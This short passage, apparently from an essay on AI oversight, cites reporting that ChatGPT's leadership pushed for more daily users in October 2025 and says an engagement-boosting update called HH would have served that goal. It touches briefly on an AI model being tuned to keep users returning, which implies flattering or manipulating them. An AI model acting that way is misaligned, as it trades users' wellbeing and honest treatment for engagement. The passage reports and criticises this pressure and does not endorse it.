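The power to block a release is hardest to use when a company wants more users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff the safer version was not connecting with people. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. An update like HH, which brought people back more often, would have helped meet that goal.
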